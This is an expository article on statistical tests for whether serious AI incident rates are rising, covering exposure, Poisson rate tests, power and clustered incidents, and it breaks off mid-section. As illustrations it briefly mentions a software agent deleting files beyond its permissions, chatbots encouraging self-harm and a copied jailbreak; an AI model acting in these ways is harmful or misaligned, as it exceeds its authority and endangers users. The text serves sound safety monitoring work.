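# Testing whether serious AI incidents are becoming more frequent: Poisson rate tests and clustered incidents

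## Counts, rates and false alarms

Companies and regulators that monitor deployed AI systems record serious incidents, such as a self-driving car hitting a cyclist, a chatbot encouraging a user to self-harm, or a software agent deleting files it had no permission to touch. They use these records to try to judge whether the systems are becoming more dangerous. This is hard because serious incidents are rare, and small counts fluctuate from one period to the next even when the underlying rate hasn't changed. Most of the methods for dealing with this problem come from medicine, engineering and disease surveillance, which have faced it for decades.

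A regulator might record 10 serious incidents in the first half of a year and 20 in the second. (Laws differ on what counts as "serious".) The regulator then has to decide whether the systems got worse and whether to order a halt.

Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is reviewing a software repair by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit. The defect could make a car pass a school bus with flashing red lights after slowing or stopping for it. Most of the incidents came after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the repair. This suggests the repair did not remove the problem. To tell whether it made the problem rarer, we would also need to know how many school buses the cars met before and after the repair.

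### Count, exposure and rate

The *incident count* is the number of recorded incidents in a stated period. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which incidents could have happened, such as miles driven, sessions or agent-hours. The *incident rate* is the count divided by the exposure.

Suppose the regulator's 10 incidents came from 5 million miles of driving and the 20 from 10 million. The rate is 2 per million miles in both halves, so the risk per mile did not change. Twice as many people may have been harmed, which could be reason enough to act, but the higher count is not evidence that the systems got worse. If the mileage had stayed at 5 million, the rate would have doubled to 4 per million miles.

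Engineers at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, track interruptions to the virtual machines that customers rent. *Annual Interruption Rate as a KPI, its measurement and comparison* (Pandey, Dang and colleagues, 2019) explains that a growing fleet produces more interruptions even if the software gets no worse, so the engineers could not tell from the total how much of an increase came from size and how much from worse software. They switched to a rate, the number of interruptions to expect from 100 machines running for a year. Their exposure includes only the time the machines are up.

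Exposure is easy to measure for cars, but Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that this is true of almost no other use of AI. In a hospital, one could divide the same harms by the number of model outputs, clinician decisions made with AI advice, or patient visits in which an AI system was active. Each unit gives a different rate, and the choice between them can even change the direction of the trend. If an operator's sessions double in both number and length, agent-hours quadruple, so a doubled incident count means a flat rate per session but a halved rate per agent-hour. The US drug regulator, the FDA, asks trial designers to settle this kind of question in the protocol, usually by choosing between the number of patients exposed and the person-years of treatment. A monitor of AI systems would do well to fix the unit in advance too, since anyone who has already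 seen the counts can pick a unit that produces the trend they want.

A raw count hides more than exposure. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists three things it hides: the harm done per unit of use, the amount of use, and the readiness of people to notice and report incidents. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that conversations in which US users turned to chatbots with thoughts of suicide or self-harm rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm per conversation therefore fell by nearly half, even though total harm grew. These figures are rough because they extend OpenAI's own numbers about ChatGPT to every other chatbot. After allowing for the uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues put the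 probability that use grew while harm per use fell at only 59%.

Dividing by exposure does not correct for changes in how readily people report incidents. Suppose 40 incidents occur in each of two half-years, with exposure unchanged. If people report a quarter of them in the first period and half in the second, the regulator sees 10 and then 20. The rate of *recorded* incidents has doubled, although the systems are as dangerous as before. Records that depend on the press share this weakness. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a count drawn from news articles, in which an article that appears more than four days after an event is likely to be counted as a separate event. A story that stays in the news can therefore raise the count by itself. No statistical test corrects for these reporting effects, because every test takes the recorded counts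 as its input.

### The Poisson process

Now suppose that exposure was the same in both halves and reporting was steady. The jump from 10 to 20 could then be explained only by a real deterioration or by chance. To work out how large an increase chance could produce, we need a model of how incidents arrive when the underlying rate is constant.

The standard model is the *Poisson process*, in which incidents arrive independently at a constant rate. MIT's *Postulates of a Poisson Process*, a textbook page, illustrates its assumptions with breakdowns of water mains. The rate is constant, so the expected number of breakdowns is the same every day. Arrivals are independent, so the number of mains that broke yesterday does not help predict how many will break today. No two breakdowns happen at the same instant. The page's counterexample to this last assumption is people injured in car accidents,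 since one crash can hurt several people at once.

All of these assumptions are open to doubt for AI systems. A model update can change the rate overnight, and a fault that surfaces one day makes a similar incident more likely the next. The Poisson process is still the natural starting point because it describes how much a count varies by chance alone.

Incident counts vary by chance more than most people expect. In a Poisson process, the variance of the count equals its mean. If a system produces an average of 15 incidents per half-year, the standard deviation is the square root of 15, or just under 4. The system will have 10 or fewer incidents in about 12% of half-years and 20 or more in another 12%, so neither of the regulator's counts would look odd on its own. Independent incidents also cluster by chance, so three in one week after a quiet month need not have a common cause.

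### Testing for a rise

A statistical test begins with a *null hypothesis*, here that the incident rate did not rise. The *p-value* is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if the null hypothesis and all the model's other assumptions were true.

If the rate and exposure both stayed the same, each of the regulator's 30 incidents was as likely to fall in the second half of the year as in the first. The p-value is then the chance of 20 or more heads in 30 tosses of a fair coin, which is 0.049. If exposure had doubled in the second half, we would expect two thirds of the incidents there even at a constant rate, and the p-value would be 0.58, which is no evidence that the rate rose. A doubling is also weaker evidence when the counts are smaller, and counts of 5 and 10 at equal exposure give a p-value of 0.15.

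The p-value of 0.049 is calculated by assuming that nothing changed, so it cannot also be the probability that nothing changed, and it does not imply a 95% probability that the systems got worse. People with statistical training often make this mistake. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and statistics teachers, and found that p-values were misread as probabilities of hypotheses in every group.

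Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) warn in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value tests every assumption used to calculate it, and a small one does not show which assumption failed. The regulator's p-value of 0.049 could come from a real rise, but it could also come from a wrong exposure figure, a change in reporting, incidents that were never independent, or a decision to compare these two half-years because the second one looked bad.

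The test above is *one-sided*, meaning that it tests only for a rise. A two-sided test, which tests for a change in either direction, would give the regulator a p-value of 0.099. Monitors of harm usually use one-sided tests because only a rise calls for action. Clinical trials use the same logic in their safety stopping rules, which pause a trial when too many patients suffer a given side effect. *TITE-Safety* (Martens, Lian and Logan, 2025) proposes rules in which the null hypothesis sets the risk at the highest tolerable level and the alternative is that the risk is higher. These rules do not let monitors stop a trial early to declare the treatment safe.

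Greenland and colleagues agree that a one-sided p-value is right when the practical question is one-sided. But a one-sided test makes significance easier to reach, and an analyst who first looks at which way the counts moved and then tests that direction at 5% is really running a 10% test. In its guidance, the FDA therefore asks investigators to justify a one-sided test in advance, and prefers a threshold of half the usual size, 2.5% where a two-sided test would use 5%. The regulator's p-value of 0.049 is significant at 5% but not at 2.5%, so whether the same 30 incidents support a halt depends on a convention that has nothing to do with the systems. This is a good reason to fix the threshold before the counts come in.

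### The two errors and what they cost

A test can raise an alarm when the rate has not risen, or stay silent when it has.

The *nominal error rate* is the false alarm probability that the user sets, often 5%. With 30 incidents and equal exposure in the two periods, a 5% rate means raising the alarm when 20 or more incidents fall in the later period. The *actual error rate* is how often the same rule raises the alarm on real data when the incident rate has not risen. Pandey, Dang and colleagues (2020) draw this distinction in *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* and prove that the two error rates are equal when the data follow the distribution that the test assumes. When the data follow some other distribution, the two generally differ, so a regulator who sets 5% for a Poisson test may get a quite different actual rate.

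*Power* is the probability that the test detects a rise of a given size. If the rate really doubled and 30 incidents occurred in all, the chance that at least 20 of them fall in the later period is 58%, so the regulator would miss the doubling about four times in ten. Power against a doubling is only 21% with 15 incidents and about 98% with 120. When there are only a handful of incidents, failing to detect a rise is therefore weak evidence that the rate has not risen.

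With a fixed amount of data, reducing false alarms means missing more real increases. If the regulator tightens the threshold from 5% to 1%, triggering the alarm takes 22 of the 30 incidents instead of 20, and the power to detect a doubling of the incident rate drops from 58% to 29%. More data makes this tradeoff less severe, but collecting it means waiting while more people are harmed.

So the threshold ought to depend on the harm each kind of error does, which the customary 5% does not reflect. A false alarm can lead to a needless halt, in which users lose a service that was as safe as ever and engineers search for a fault that does not exist. *A Bayesian spatio‐temporal approach for real‐time detection of disease outbreaks* notes that frequent false alarms are also expensive and lead the public to distrust the warning system. If a deterioration is missed, a more dangerous system stays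 in use, and the harm continues until the evidence becomes too strong to overlook. The FDA's guidance, in its passage on safety evaluation, treats the miss as usually the more worrying error. That seems right for serious AI incidents too, at least where a pause is short and reversible. It is less obvious where the system itself prevents harm, because a needless halt can then injure people as well.

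### Clusters

A *cluster* is a group of incidents that share one cause. On Azure, for example, several virtual machines run on one physical computer, and when that computer fails they all go down together. A log that lists each customer separately might then show ten interruptions from one failure. Pandey and colleagues (2019) report that the variance of Azure's reboot counts was always much higher than the mean, whereas in a Poisson process the two are equal. They think shared failures of this kind are probably the main reason. Deployed AI systems are at least as exposed to clustering, since thousands of copies can run the same model and a faulty update reaches all of them.

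Clusters matter because the coin-toss argument is valid only if incidents are independent. Suppose that every cause produces exactly five incidents. Then the regulator's 10 incidents followed by 20 came from two causes followed by four. If causes arrive at a steady rate, this is like getting four heads in six tosses of a fair coin, and four or more heads turn up 34% of the time. A rule that raises an alarm at 20 incidents out of 30 would have a nominal false alarm rate of 5% but, in this example, an actual rate of 34%.

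Twenty incidents from four causes are much weaker evidence about whether the rate has risen than twenty from separate causes, because the regulator has seen only four things go wrong. The damage is just as great, and the victims are owed the same attention. The regulator may not know at the time that the incidents are linked, because reports arrive one by one and it can take an investigation to establish which share a cause.

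## The exact one-sided test for two Poisson rates

If we assume for now that the incidents are independent, the coin-toss calculation for the regulator's 10 and 20 incidents is one case of a general test that takes any two counts and any two exposures. Józef Przyborowski and Henryk Wilenski published the test in 1940, using the example of a buyer of clover seed who wants to know whether a sack contains more dodder, a parasitic weed, than the seller's sample suggested.

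Statisticians usually call this the conditional test. Pandey and colleagues call it the *rate test* and use it at Azure to judge whether a new software feature has made failures more frequent.

### How the unknown rate drops out

The earlier and later periods have exposures t₀ and t₁ and incident counts n₀ and n₁, with total n = n₀ + n₁. If the underlying incident rates are λ₀ and λ₁, the expected counts are λ₀t₀ and λ₁t₁.

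Under the null hypothesis the two rates are equal, but nobody knows their common value, and the probability of the data depends on it. If the system averages 15 incidents per half-year, the chance of exactly 10 in the first half-year and exactly 20 in the second is 0.20%. If it averages 12, the chance is 0.10%. Statisticians call the common rate a *nuisance parameter* because it affects the probability but isn't what they want to learn about.

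Przyborowski and Wilenski solved this by taking the total, here 30, as given and looking only at how it divides between the periods. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, and its mean is the sum of their means. A total of 30 therefore has a 7.3% chance if the average is 15 per half-year and a 3.6% chance if it is 12. Dividing the chance of the two counts by the chance of their total gives 2.8% in both cases, so the result doesn't depend on the average.

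The algebra is the same for any counts and exposures. The probability of the two counts is

[e^(−λ₀t₀) (λ₀t₀)^n₀ / n₀!] × [e^(−λ₁t₁) (λ₁t₁)^n₁ / n₁!]

and the probability of their total is

e^(−λ₀t₀ − λ₁t₁) (λ₀t₀ + λ₁t₁)^n / n!

When we divide the first by the second, the exponentials cancel and leave

n! / (n₀! n₁!) × (1 − s)^n₀ × s^n₁, where s = λ₁t₁ / (λ₀t₀ + λ₁t₁).

This is the binomial probability of n₁ heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability s. If the rates are equal, λ cancels and s = t₁ / (t₀ + t₁), the later period's share of the exposure.

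Cousins, Linnemann and Tucker, in *Evaluation of three methods for calculating statistical significance*, describe the same step as splitting the probability of the two counts into two factors. The first concerns only the total, and the second concerns only how that total is divided. All the information about the *ratio* of the rates is in the second factor, but the total still matters because it sets the number of tosses.

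The p-value is the chance of n₁ or more heads when s is the later period's share of exposure:

p-value = sum, from j = n₁ to n, of [n! / (j! (n − j)!)] × s^j × (1 − s)^(n − j)

The calculation assumes equal rates, but it also covers a fall in the rate, since a fall makes a high later count even less likely. Pandey and colleagues' final formula, for Poisson rates, has a misprint in the binomial coefficient, so their general binomial version is the better one to copy.

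### Ten incidents, then twenty

With equal exposure, s is one half. The chance of exactly 20 heads in 30 tosses is 2.80%, of exactly 21 is 1.33%, of exactly 22 is 0.55%, and of 23 or more is 0.26%. These chances add up to 4.94%, the regulator's p-value of 0.049.

If exposure in the later period was twice that in the earlier period, s is two thirds, which gives the p-value of 0.58 reported above. For the p-value to be below 5%, at least 25 of the 30 incidents would have to fall in the later period.

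Much smaller errors in exposure also matter when the result is this close to the threshold. The p-value rises to 0.052 if the later exposure was 1% larger than the regulator thought, and to 0.082 if it was 10% larger. The test assumes that exposure is known exactly, which is optimistic for most AI systems.

*Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*, by Gu, Ng and colleagues, gives a medical example with unequal exposures. Among women treated for tuberculosis, those examined with X-ray fluoroscopy developed 41 breast cancers in 28,010 person-years, and those not examined with it developed 15 in 19,017. The first count is almost three times the second, but the first group had 60% of the person-years, so its rate is 1.9 times as high. The rate test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.02.

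The rate can vary within each period. If a driving system has more incidents on winter nights than on summer afternoons, its half-yearly count is still Poisson as long as the incidents are independent, and the test compares the average rates of the two periods. But if one period contains more winter than the other, the seasonal pattern can make the average rates differ even when the system's safety has not changed.

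A p-value doesn't show how large the rise was. *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates* (Fay, 2022) explains how to get confidence limits for the ratio of the rates by converting the standard limits for a coin's probability of heads. For 10 and 20 incidents at equal exposure, the best estimate is that the rate doubled. The 90% interval (5% in each tail) runs from 1.0 to 4.2, so the data are about as consistent with no rise as with a quadrupling.

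In the two-sided case, software can report a p-value and a confidence interval that contradict each other. Fay (2026), in *exactci*, shows that the standard function in R, a statistical programming language, gives a p-value of 0.042 for 2 events in 17,877 units of exposure against 10 in 20,000, but a 95% interval for the ratio of the rates that includes 1. This happens because the function defines "extreme" differently for the p-value and the interval. A one-sided test avoids the problem because it adds up the probability in only one tail.

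### In what sense the test is optimal

Pandey and colleagues call the rate test "uniformly most powerful", which would mean that, of all tests with the same limit on false alarms, it has the best chance of detecting a rise of any size from any starting rate. They cite the standard textbook, Lehmann and Romano's *Testing Statistical Hypotheses*, but the result there is narrower.

The stronger claim does hold when the baseline rate is known, for example if long records had fixed it at exactly 10 incidents per half-year. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test against any particular higher rate raises the alarm when the observed count is sufficiently more probable at that rate than at the baseline. For Poisson counts, that ratio of probabilities grows with the count, whichever higher rate we choose, so the best test always raises the alarm when the count is high enough. The cutoff depends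 only on the baseline and the permitted false alarm probability, so the same test is best against every higher rate. This result is the Karlin–Rubin theorem, and the lecture notes *Testing* list the Poisson among the distributions it covers.

If the baseline were known to be 10, the p-value for 20 incidents would be 0.0035, about a fourteenth of the 0.049 from the rate test. The rate test gives a larger p-value because it allows for uncertainty in the baseline. An earlier count of 10 could easily come from a true average of 14, and 20 incidents would then be much less surprising.

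Linnemann, in *Measures of Significance in HEP and Astrophysics*, averages the known-baseline p-value over every possible baseline, weighting each baseline by how plausible it is given the earlier count. If all baselines were equally plausible before taking that count into account, the average is exactly the p-value from the rate test.

Treating the earlier rate as known exactly can greatly overstate the evidence for an increase when exposure is growing fast. One of Linnemann's test cases has 10 events in the first observation and 200 in the second, with ten times the exposure. The estimated rate doubled, and the rate test gives a p-value of about 0.014. Scaling the 10 events up to 100 and treating that as a known baseline would give a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. A company whose usage has grown tenfold since its first safety report could make this mistake innocently.

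With two unknown rates, no test is uniformly most powerful. Lehmann and Romano show that the rate test is the most powerful among *unbiased* tests, meaning tests that are at least as likely to raise the alarm when the rate has risen as when it has not. So if another test with a 5% limit on false alarms is better at detecting one rise, it must detect some other rise less than 5% of the time, which is worse than ignoring the data and raising the alarm at random one time in twenty. It seems reasonable to rule such tests out.

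Physicists have derived the test in a different way. Fleysher, Fleysher and colleagues (2003) consider only tests whose false alarm probability does not depend on the unknown common rate, and prove that the rate test is the most powerful of these. The claim in their title, *The uniformly most powerful test of statistical significance for counting-type experiments*, therefore also holds only within a restricted class of tests. They note that Przyborowski and Wilenski had already proposed the test on intuitive grounds.

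### Why whole numbers make the test conservative

The optimality result also requires the test to raise false alarms with a probability of exactly 5%. Counts are whole numbers, so usually no cutoff achieves this.

With 15 incidents and equal exposure in the two periods, 12 or more fall in the later period 1.8% of the time if the rate has not changed, and 11 or more do so 5.9% of the time. A regulator who wants a false-alarm rate of at most 5% therefore has to use 12 as the threshold, which gives a rate of only 1.8%. The test that Lehmann and Romano prove optimal uses randomization to bring the rate up to exactly 5%. Peña (2012), in *Sample Sizes to Compare Two Poisson Rates*, gives the rule, which is to raise the alarm above a certain count and to raise it with a fixed probability at exactly that count. Here the regulator would raise the alarm at 12 or more, and with probability 0.78 at exactly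 11. This increases the power against a doubling of the rate from 21% to 36%.

Regulators would not want to use a randomised test, because two officials with identical data could reach opposite decisions, and a company ordered to halt because of a random draw would have good reason to complain. Lehmann and Romano write, about a closely related test, that randomisation is usually unacceptable in practice. *Minimally Discrete and Minimally Randomized p-Values* (2026) adds that randomised p-values can vary more than ordinary ones, which makes a finding less likely to replicate.

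Without the random draw, the test is *conservative*, meaning it raises fewer false alarms than the user allowed, so it also misses more real increases. The table shows the effect for equal exposure and a nominal error rate of 5%.

| Total incidents | Later incidents needed for an alarm | False alarm probability | Power against a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.1% | 13% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.1% | 10% |
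| 15 | 12 | 1.8% | 21% |
| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 30% |
| 30 | 20 | 4.9% | 58% |
| 54 | 34 | 3.8% | 77% |
| 120 | 70 | 4.1% | 98% |

The false alarm probability rises and falls as the total number of incidents grows, because the cutoff must be a whole number and only some totals have one with a probability close to 5%. The regulator's total of 30 is one of them. Power can even fall as incidents accumulate, as it does between 5 and 10.

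Cousins and colleagues point out that the ordinary test, without randomisation, need not be the most powerful unbiased test, and warn that it can be severely conservative at very low counts. Several tests that do not condition on the total, such as the E-test, recover some of the lost power.

A simpler remedy is the *mid-p value*, which *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (2009) traces to Lancaster. It adds half the probability of the observed result to the full probability of anything more extreme. For 10 and then 20 incidents, it gives 0.035 instead of 0.049. For 4 and then 11, it gives 0.038 instead of 0.059, so the regulator would now raise the alarm when 11 or more of 15 incidents fall in the second period. That happens 5.9% of the time when the underlying rate has not changed, so the mid-p value does not guarantee that false alarms stay below 5%.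 I expect an internal safety team to accept this in exchange for more power, but a regulator whose orders end up in court to prefer the guarantee.

### How many incidents the regulator needs

The binomial distribution also gives a planning formula. Let s be the later period's share of incidents if the rate stayed the same, and a its share if the rate rose by the factor the regulator wants to detect. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, the normal approximation to the binomial gives a total of about

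n = [(1.645 √(s(1 − s)) + 0.842 √(a(1 − a))) / (a − s)]²

A standard normal variable exceeds the two constants 5% and 20% of the time. With equal exposure, s is 0.5. If the rate doubles, a is two thirds, and the formula gives a required total of 54 incidents over both periods. A 50% rise makes a equal to 0.6 and requires about 152 incidents, and a 25% rise requires about 500. Peña's tables, which use a slightly different normal approximation, imply almost the same totals.

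These figures are a little too low. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, calculated the power of the rate test exactly by adding the probabilities of all pairs of counts that would raise the alarm. Their smallest designs with 80% power have an expected total of 60 incidents to detect a doubling and 165 to detect a 50% rise. Part of the gap comes from the whole-number cutoffs, which hold the false alarm probability to only 3.7% in the design for a doubling.

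Peña also offers a more cautious method, which requires about 84 and 225. It allows separately for the chance that the incidents divide misleadingly and the chance that there are too few of them to detect a rise. It finds a total large enough for 89% power, then enough exposure to reach that total with 89% probability, which together guarantee at least 80% power. Peña acknowledges that this requires more data than necessary. I would use the normal approximation for a first estimate and then check it with an exact calculation, which a computer can do almost instantly.

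A doubled rate is harder to detect when use grows quickly. If exposure doubles between the periods, the formula gives about 70 incidents. If exposure grows tenfold, it gives about 230, of which only 11 or so would come from the earlier period. That small earlier count limits the test's power, and since nobody can go back and add to it, collecting more recent data doesn't help much.

All of these plans require a guess at the baseline rate, and Lehmann and Romano prove that no fixed amount of exposure is enough without one. However long the periods are, if incidents are rare enough, both counts will probably be zero and the power against a doubling falls towards 5%. Their solution is to observe both groups until the total number of incidents reaches a number fixed in advance. This suits a company that runs an old and a new version of a system side by side, but it doesn't work for comparing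 this year with last year, because last year's exposure can't be extended.

### Zero and near-zero counts

For the most serious harms, the earlier count is often zero. The estimated ratio of rates is then infinite and therefore useless, but the rate test still works. Because all the incidents fell in the later period, the p-value is s to the power n₁. With equal exposure, five incidents after none give a p-value of 1/32, or 0.031, and four give 1/16, or 0.063. So at equal exposure, no result can be significant at the 5% level with four or fewer incidents in total.

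Przyborowski and Wilenski's seed buyer was in this position. In Krishnamoorthy and Thomson's account of the example, the sample taken before shipping contained no dodder seeds and the one taken on arrival contained three. The one-sided p-value is 1/8, which is too large to establish that the buyer was cheated, though the buyer may well have been.

These thresholds depend heavily on exposure. If the first period had no incidents, the regulator needs eight in the second when exposure doubled, and 32 when it grew tenfold. If exposure was instead ten times as large in the first period as in the second, two incidents are enough, with a p-value of 0.008. For example, two deaths in the month after a release would meet the threshold if the previous ten months had none, use was steady throughout, and the company did not choose that month because of the deaths.

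When both counts are zero, there are no incidents to test. A regulator can still use the amount of exposure to put an upper limit on the incident rate, but can't tell whether the rate rose.

The rate test addresses only whether the frequency changed. A regulator can be justified in ordering a halt after one death, rather than waiting for five, if the investigation finds a fault that will recur.

### Testing for more than a tolerated rise

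With large counts, the test can give a small p-value even when the increase is small. If a chatbot operator logged 10,000 policy violations in one quarter and 10,300 in the next, at equal exposure, the p-value would be 0.018. If the violations are independent, the rise is probably real, but it's only 3%, and few people would halt a service over it.

The cure is to change the null hypothesis from "the rate did not rise" to "the rate rose by no more than a factor c", where c is the largest rise the regulator will tolerate. Lehmann and Romano's derivation covers this case. The coin's probability of heads becomes

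s = c t₁ / (t₀ + c t₁)

and the rest of the calculation stays the same. For the regulator's 10 and 20 incidents, the p-value goes from 0.049 with no tolerance to 0.15 if the regulator tolerates a 25% rise, and to 0.29 at 50%. To show a rise of more than 25% with 30 incidents in all, at least 22 would have to fall in the later period.

In this formula c appears only as a multiplier of t₁, so tolerating a 10% rise has the same effect as adding 10% to the later exposure. A regulator who suspects that the operator's exposure figures understate recent use by up to 10% can therefore test against c = 1.1, and an alarm will still be valid if the suspicion is right. As with the threshold, the regulator should choose c before seeing the counts.

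### A proposal for severe security incidents

Rass (2017), in *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part Three)*, proposed using the rate test on severe incidents to check whether a company's new way of choosing its security defences works. The company serves as its own control group by counting severe incidents before and after the change, then applying the test. Rass tests for a fall in the rate instead of a rise, so the two periods swap roles. The company has to decide in advance how large a loss counts as severe, for instance from the distribution of its past losses.

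Rass requires the two periods to be equally long and each to have a constant rate. Both conditions are stricter than necessary, since the test allows for unequal exposure and only needs incidents within each period to be independent. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the new defences from that of other changes at the same time, such as attackers moving on to easier targets.

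The test is valid only for independent incidents, so the company must first trace incidents to their causes and count all the damage from one cause, such as a single long-running intrusion, as one incident.

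## How clustered incidents inflate the error rate

Often a company can't trace every incident to its cause before a decision is due, so it counts linked incidents as independent in the rate test. The number of extra false alarms this produces depends mainly on the *dispersion ratio*, φ, which is the variance of the count divided by its mean.

The dispersion φ is the variance of the incident counts divided by their mean, across many half-years with the same exposure and no long-run change in the system's safety. If incidents follow a Poisson process, φ is 1. If φ is above 1, the counts are *overdispersed*, meaning they vary more than the test allows for, so more of their swings look like real changes. This can happen because one cause produces several incidents, the incident rate varies from period to period, or one incident triggers others.

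### Several incidents from one cause

Suppose causes, such as faulty updates or outages, arrive as a Poisson process with an average of ν per period, and each one produces a random number C of incidents. This is a *compound Poisson process*. The mean number of incidents per period is νE[C], where E[C] is the average cluster size.

To get the variance, sort the causes by how many incidents they produce. The causes that produce exactly five incidents form a Poisson process of their own. If there are ν₅ of them per period on average, their number has variance ν₅, and the number of incidents they produce has variance 25ν₅, because multiplying a quantity by 5 multiplies its variance by 25. Adding up all the cluster sizes gives a total variance of νE[C²], where E[C²] is the average of the squared cluster size. Dividing by the mean gives

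φ = E[C²] / E[C]

If every cluster has the same size, φ equals that size, such as 2 for pairs. If sizes vary, the largest clusters affect φ most. Suppose nine causes in ten produce a single incident and the tenth produces ten. The average cluster size is only 1.9, but φ is 10.9/1.9, or 5.7. This is because φ is the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen incident belongs to, and more than half of all incidents in this example belong to clusters of ten.

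Pandey and colleagues use this model for Azure, where C is the number of virtual machines on a computer that fails. Their 2019 and 2020 papers both print the variance with E[C]², the square of the average, instead of E[C²], the average of the square. The two are equal only when all clusters are the same size. In the example above, the printed formula would give a φ of 1.9 instead of 5.7, so anyone who copies it could badly underestimate the effect of clustering.

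### A rate that varies between periods

Counts can be overdispersed even if every incident has its own cause. The weather, the mix of users and the model version all change, so one half-year can be riskier than the next without any lasting trend. In a *mixed Poisson process*, each period has its own rate L, drawn from a distribution, and incidents are independent once the rate is fixed.

The count then varies for two reasons. Even at a known rate, chance contributes a variance equal to the mean, which averages out to tE[L] for exposure t. The variation in the rate adds t²V[L], where V[L] is the variance of the rate. If μ = tE[L] is the mean count, then

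variance = μ + kμ², where k = V[L] / E[L]²

So k is the square of the ratio of the rate's standard deviation to its mean. If the standard deviation is 20% of the mean, k is 0.04, and if it is 50%, k is 0.25.

This formula holds for any distribution of rates. The usual choice is the gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers, because it makes the algebra easy. With shape m and a second parameter θ, it has mean m/θ and variance m/θ². To find the probability of n incidents, multiply the Poisson probability of n at a given rate λ by the gamma density of that rate, and integrate over all rates:

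∫₀^∞ [e^(−λt) (λt)^n / n!] × [θ^m λ^(m−1) e^(−θλ) / Γ(m)] dλ = [Γ(n + m) / (n! Γ(m))] × [θ / (θ + t)]^m × [t / (θ + t)]^n

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The right-hand side is the *negative binomial distribution*, with mean μ = mt/θ and k = 1/m. As k shrinks to zero, the rate stops varying and the distribution becomes Poisson.

### One incident that triggers others

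A user who tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions may post the method online, and others may copy it. Pandey and colleagues describe this kind of process as one whose rate jumps after each event and then gradually falls back.

The effect on φ can be large. Suppose each incident, including those that were themselves triggered, directly triggers r others on average. If the number it triggers is Poisson and the chains finish within the period, φ is 1/(1 − r)². When r is 0.5, the average chain has only two incidents, but φ is 4 because a few chains grow long.

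Pandey and colleagues attribute Azure's overdispersion to shared hardware rather than timing, because machines become more likely to fail the longer they run. If that effect were dominant, failures would be spaced more evenly than in a Poisson process, and φ would be below 1. Azure's φ is far above 1. This is a good argument against wear as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out a failure rate that varies from week to week across the whole fleet.

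### Why the counts can't identify the mechanism

Consider three explanations of a system that averages 15 incidents per half-year:

- Causes arrive at an average of 6.9 per half-year. Of these, 54% produce one incident, 20% produce two, 10% produce three, and the rest produce more.
- Every incident has its own cause, but each half-year has its own rate, drawn from a gamma distribution with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 6.7.
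- The rate starts each half-year at 6.9 per half-year, and every incident raises it by 1.4 until the half-year ends.

All three explanations give exactly the same negative binomial distribution of half-yearly totals, with φ equal to 4, so no number of these totals could distinguish between them. Under each explanation, the chance of 30 or more incidents in a half-year is 4.9%, compared with 0.04% for a Poisson process with the same mean.

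*Intrinsic Randomness in Epidemic Modelling Beyond Statistical Uncertainty* (2022) derives the result that clusters and varying rates can produce the same distribution of counts. If the number of causes is Poisson and the cluster sizes follow the logarithmic distribution, in which the probability of size c is proportional to q^c/c for some q between 0 and 1, the total number of incidents follows a negative binomial distribution. In the example, q is 0.75 and the average number of causes is 5 × ln 4, or about 6.9.

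According to Coly, Yao and colleagues (2016), in *Distributions to model overdispersed count data*, Greenwood and Yule derived the negative binomial distribution in 1920 by supposing that people differ in their risk, and Eggenberger and Pólya derived it in 1923 by supposing that one event makes the next more likely. Later writers called these "false" and "true" contagion, respectively, and Gurland concluded that the data alone can't always distinguish them.

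The names can confuse readers who look up the formulas, because "compound" has changed meaning. Coly and colleagues explain that Feller used it in 1943 for the model with varying rates, which most people now call a mixture. Long still uses the older sense in *Derivation of the negative binomial distribution from the compound Poisson process*, so the "compound" process there is the one this section calls mixed.

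More detailed assumptions can sometimes separate the mechanisms. Mori (2026), in *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts*, tried this with Moody's yearly counts of corporate defaults from 1920 to 2023. Mori first let the probability of default vary from year to year, then tested whether adding contagion improved the fit. Contagion in which every default adds to the risk for other firms improved the fit substantially for all companies together and for those with low credit ratings. Mori also tested contagion in which a single infectious default exposes all firms to a fixed extra risk, but the year-to-year variation could account for most of its effect. The evidence was much weaker for companies with high ratings, which averaged only about two defaults a year.

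Mori had 104 years of data, averaging about 40 defaults a year, and the answer still depended on the type of contagion and the companies' credit rating. A regulator with a few half-yearly totals of AI incidents has little hope of doing the same. Investigating individual incidents is more promising, because incident reports can show that ten failures followed the same update.

How the regulator should handle the counts depends on the mechanism. Grouping incidents by cause solves the problem if they come in clusters, but not if the rate varies, because bad weather, for example, can lead to many otherwise unrelated incidents in the same half-year. The mechanism also determines how φ changes with exposure. If use doubles in the example above, φ stays at 4 under the cluster explanation but rises to 7 under the varying-rate one. This difference can't be seen when every period has the same exposure.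 *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data* (2024) notes that in laboratory safety tests with equal exposures, the negative binomial model inflates the Poisson variance by a constant factor, just like a model with a fixed φ.

### Ten and twenty incidents again

Clusters of a fixed size are the easiest case because the coin-toss argument still applies to causes. Pandey and colleagues prove that, given the total, the number of causes in the later period follows the same binomial distribution as independent incidents would.

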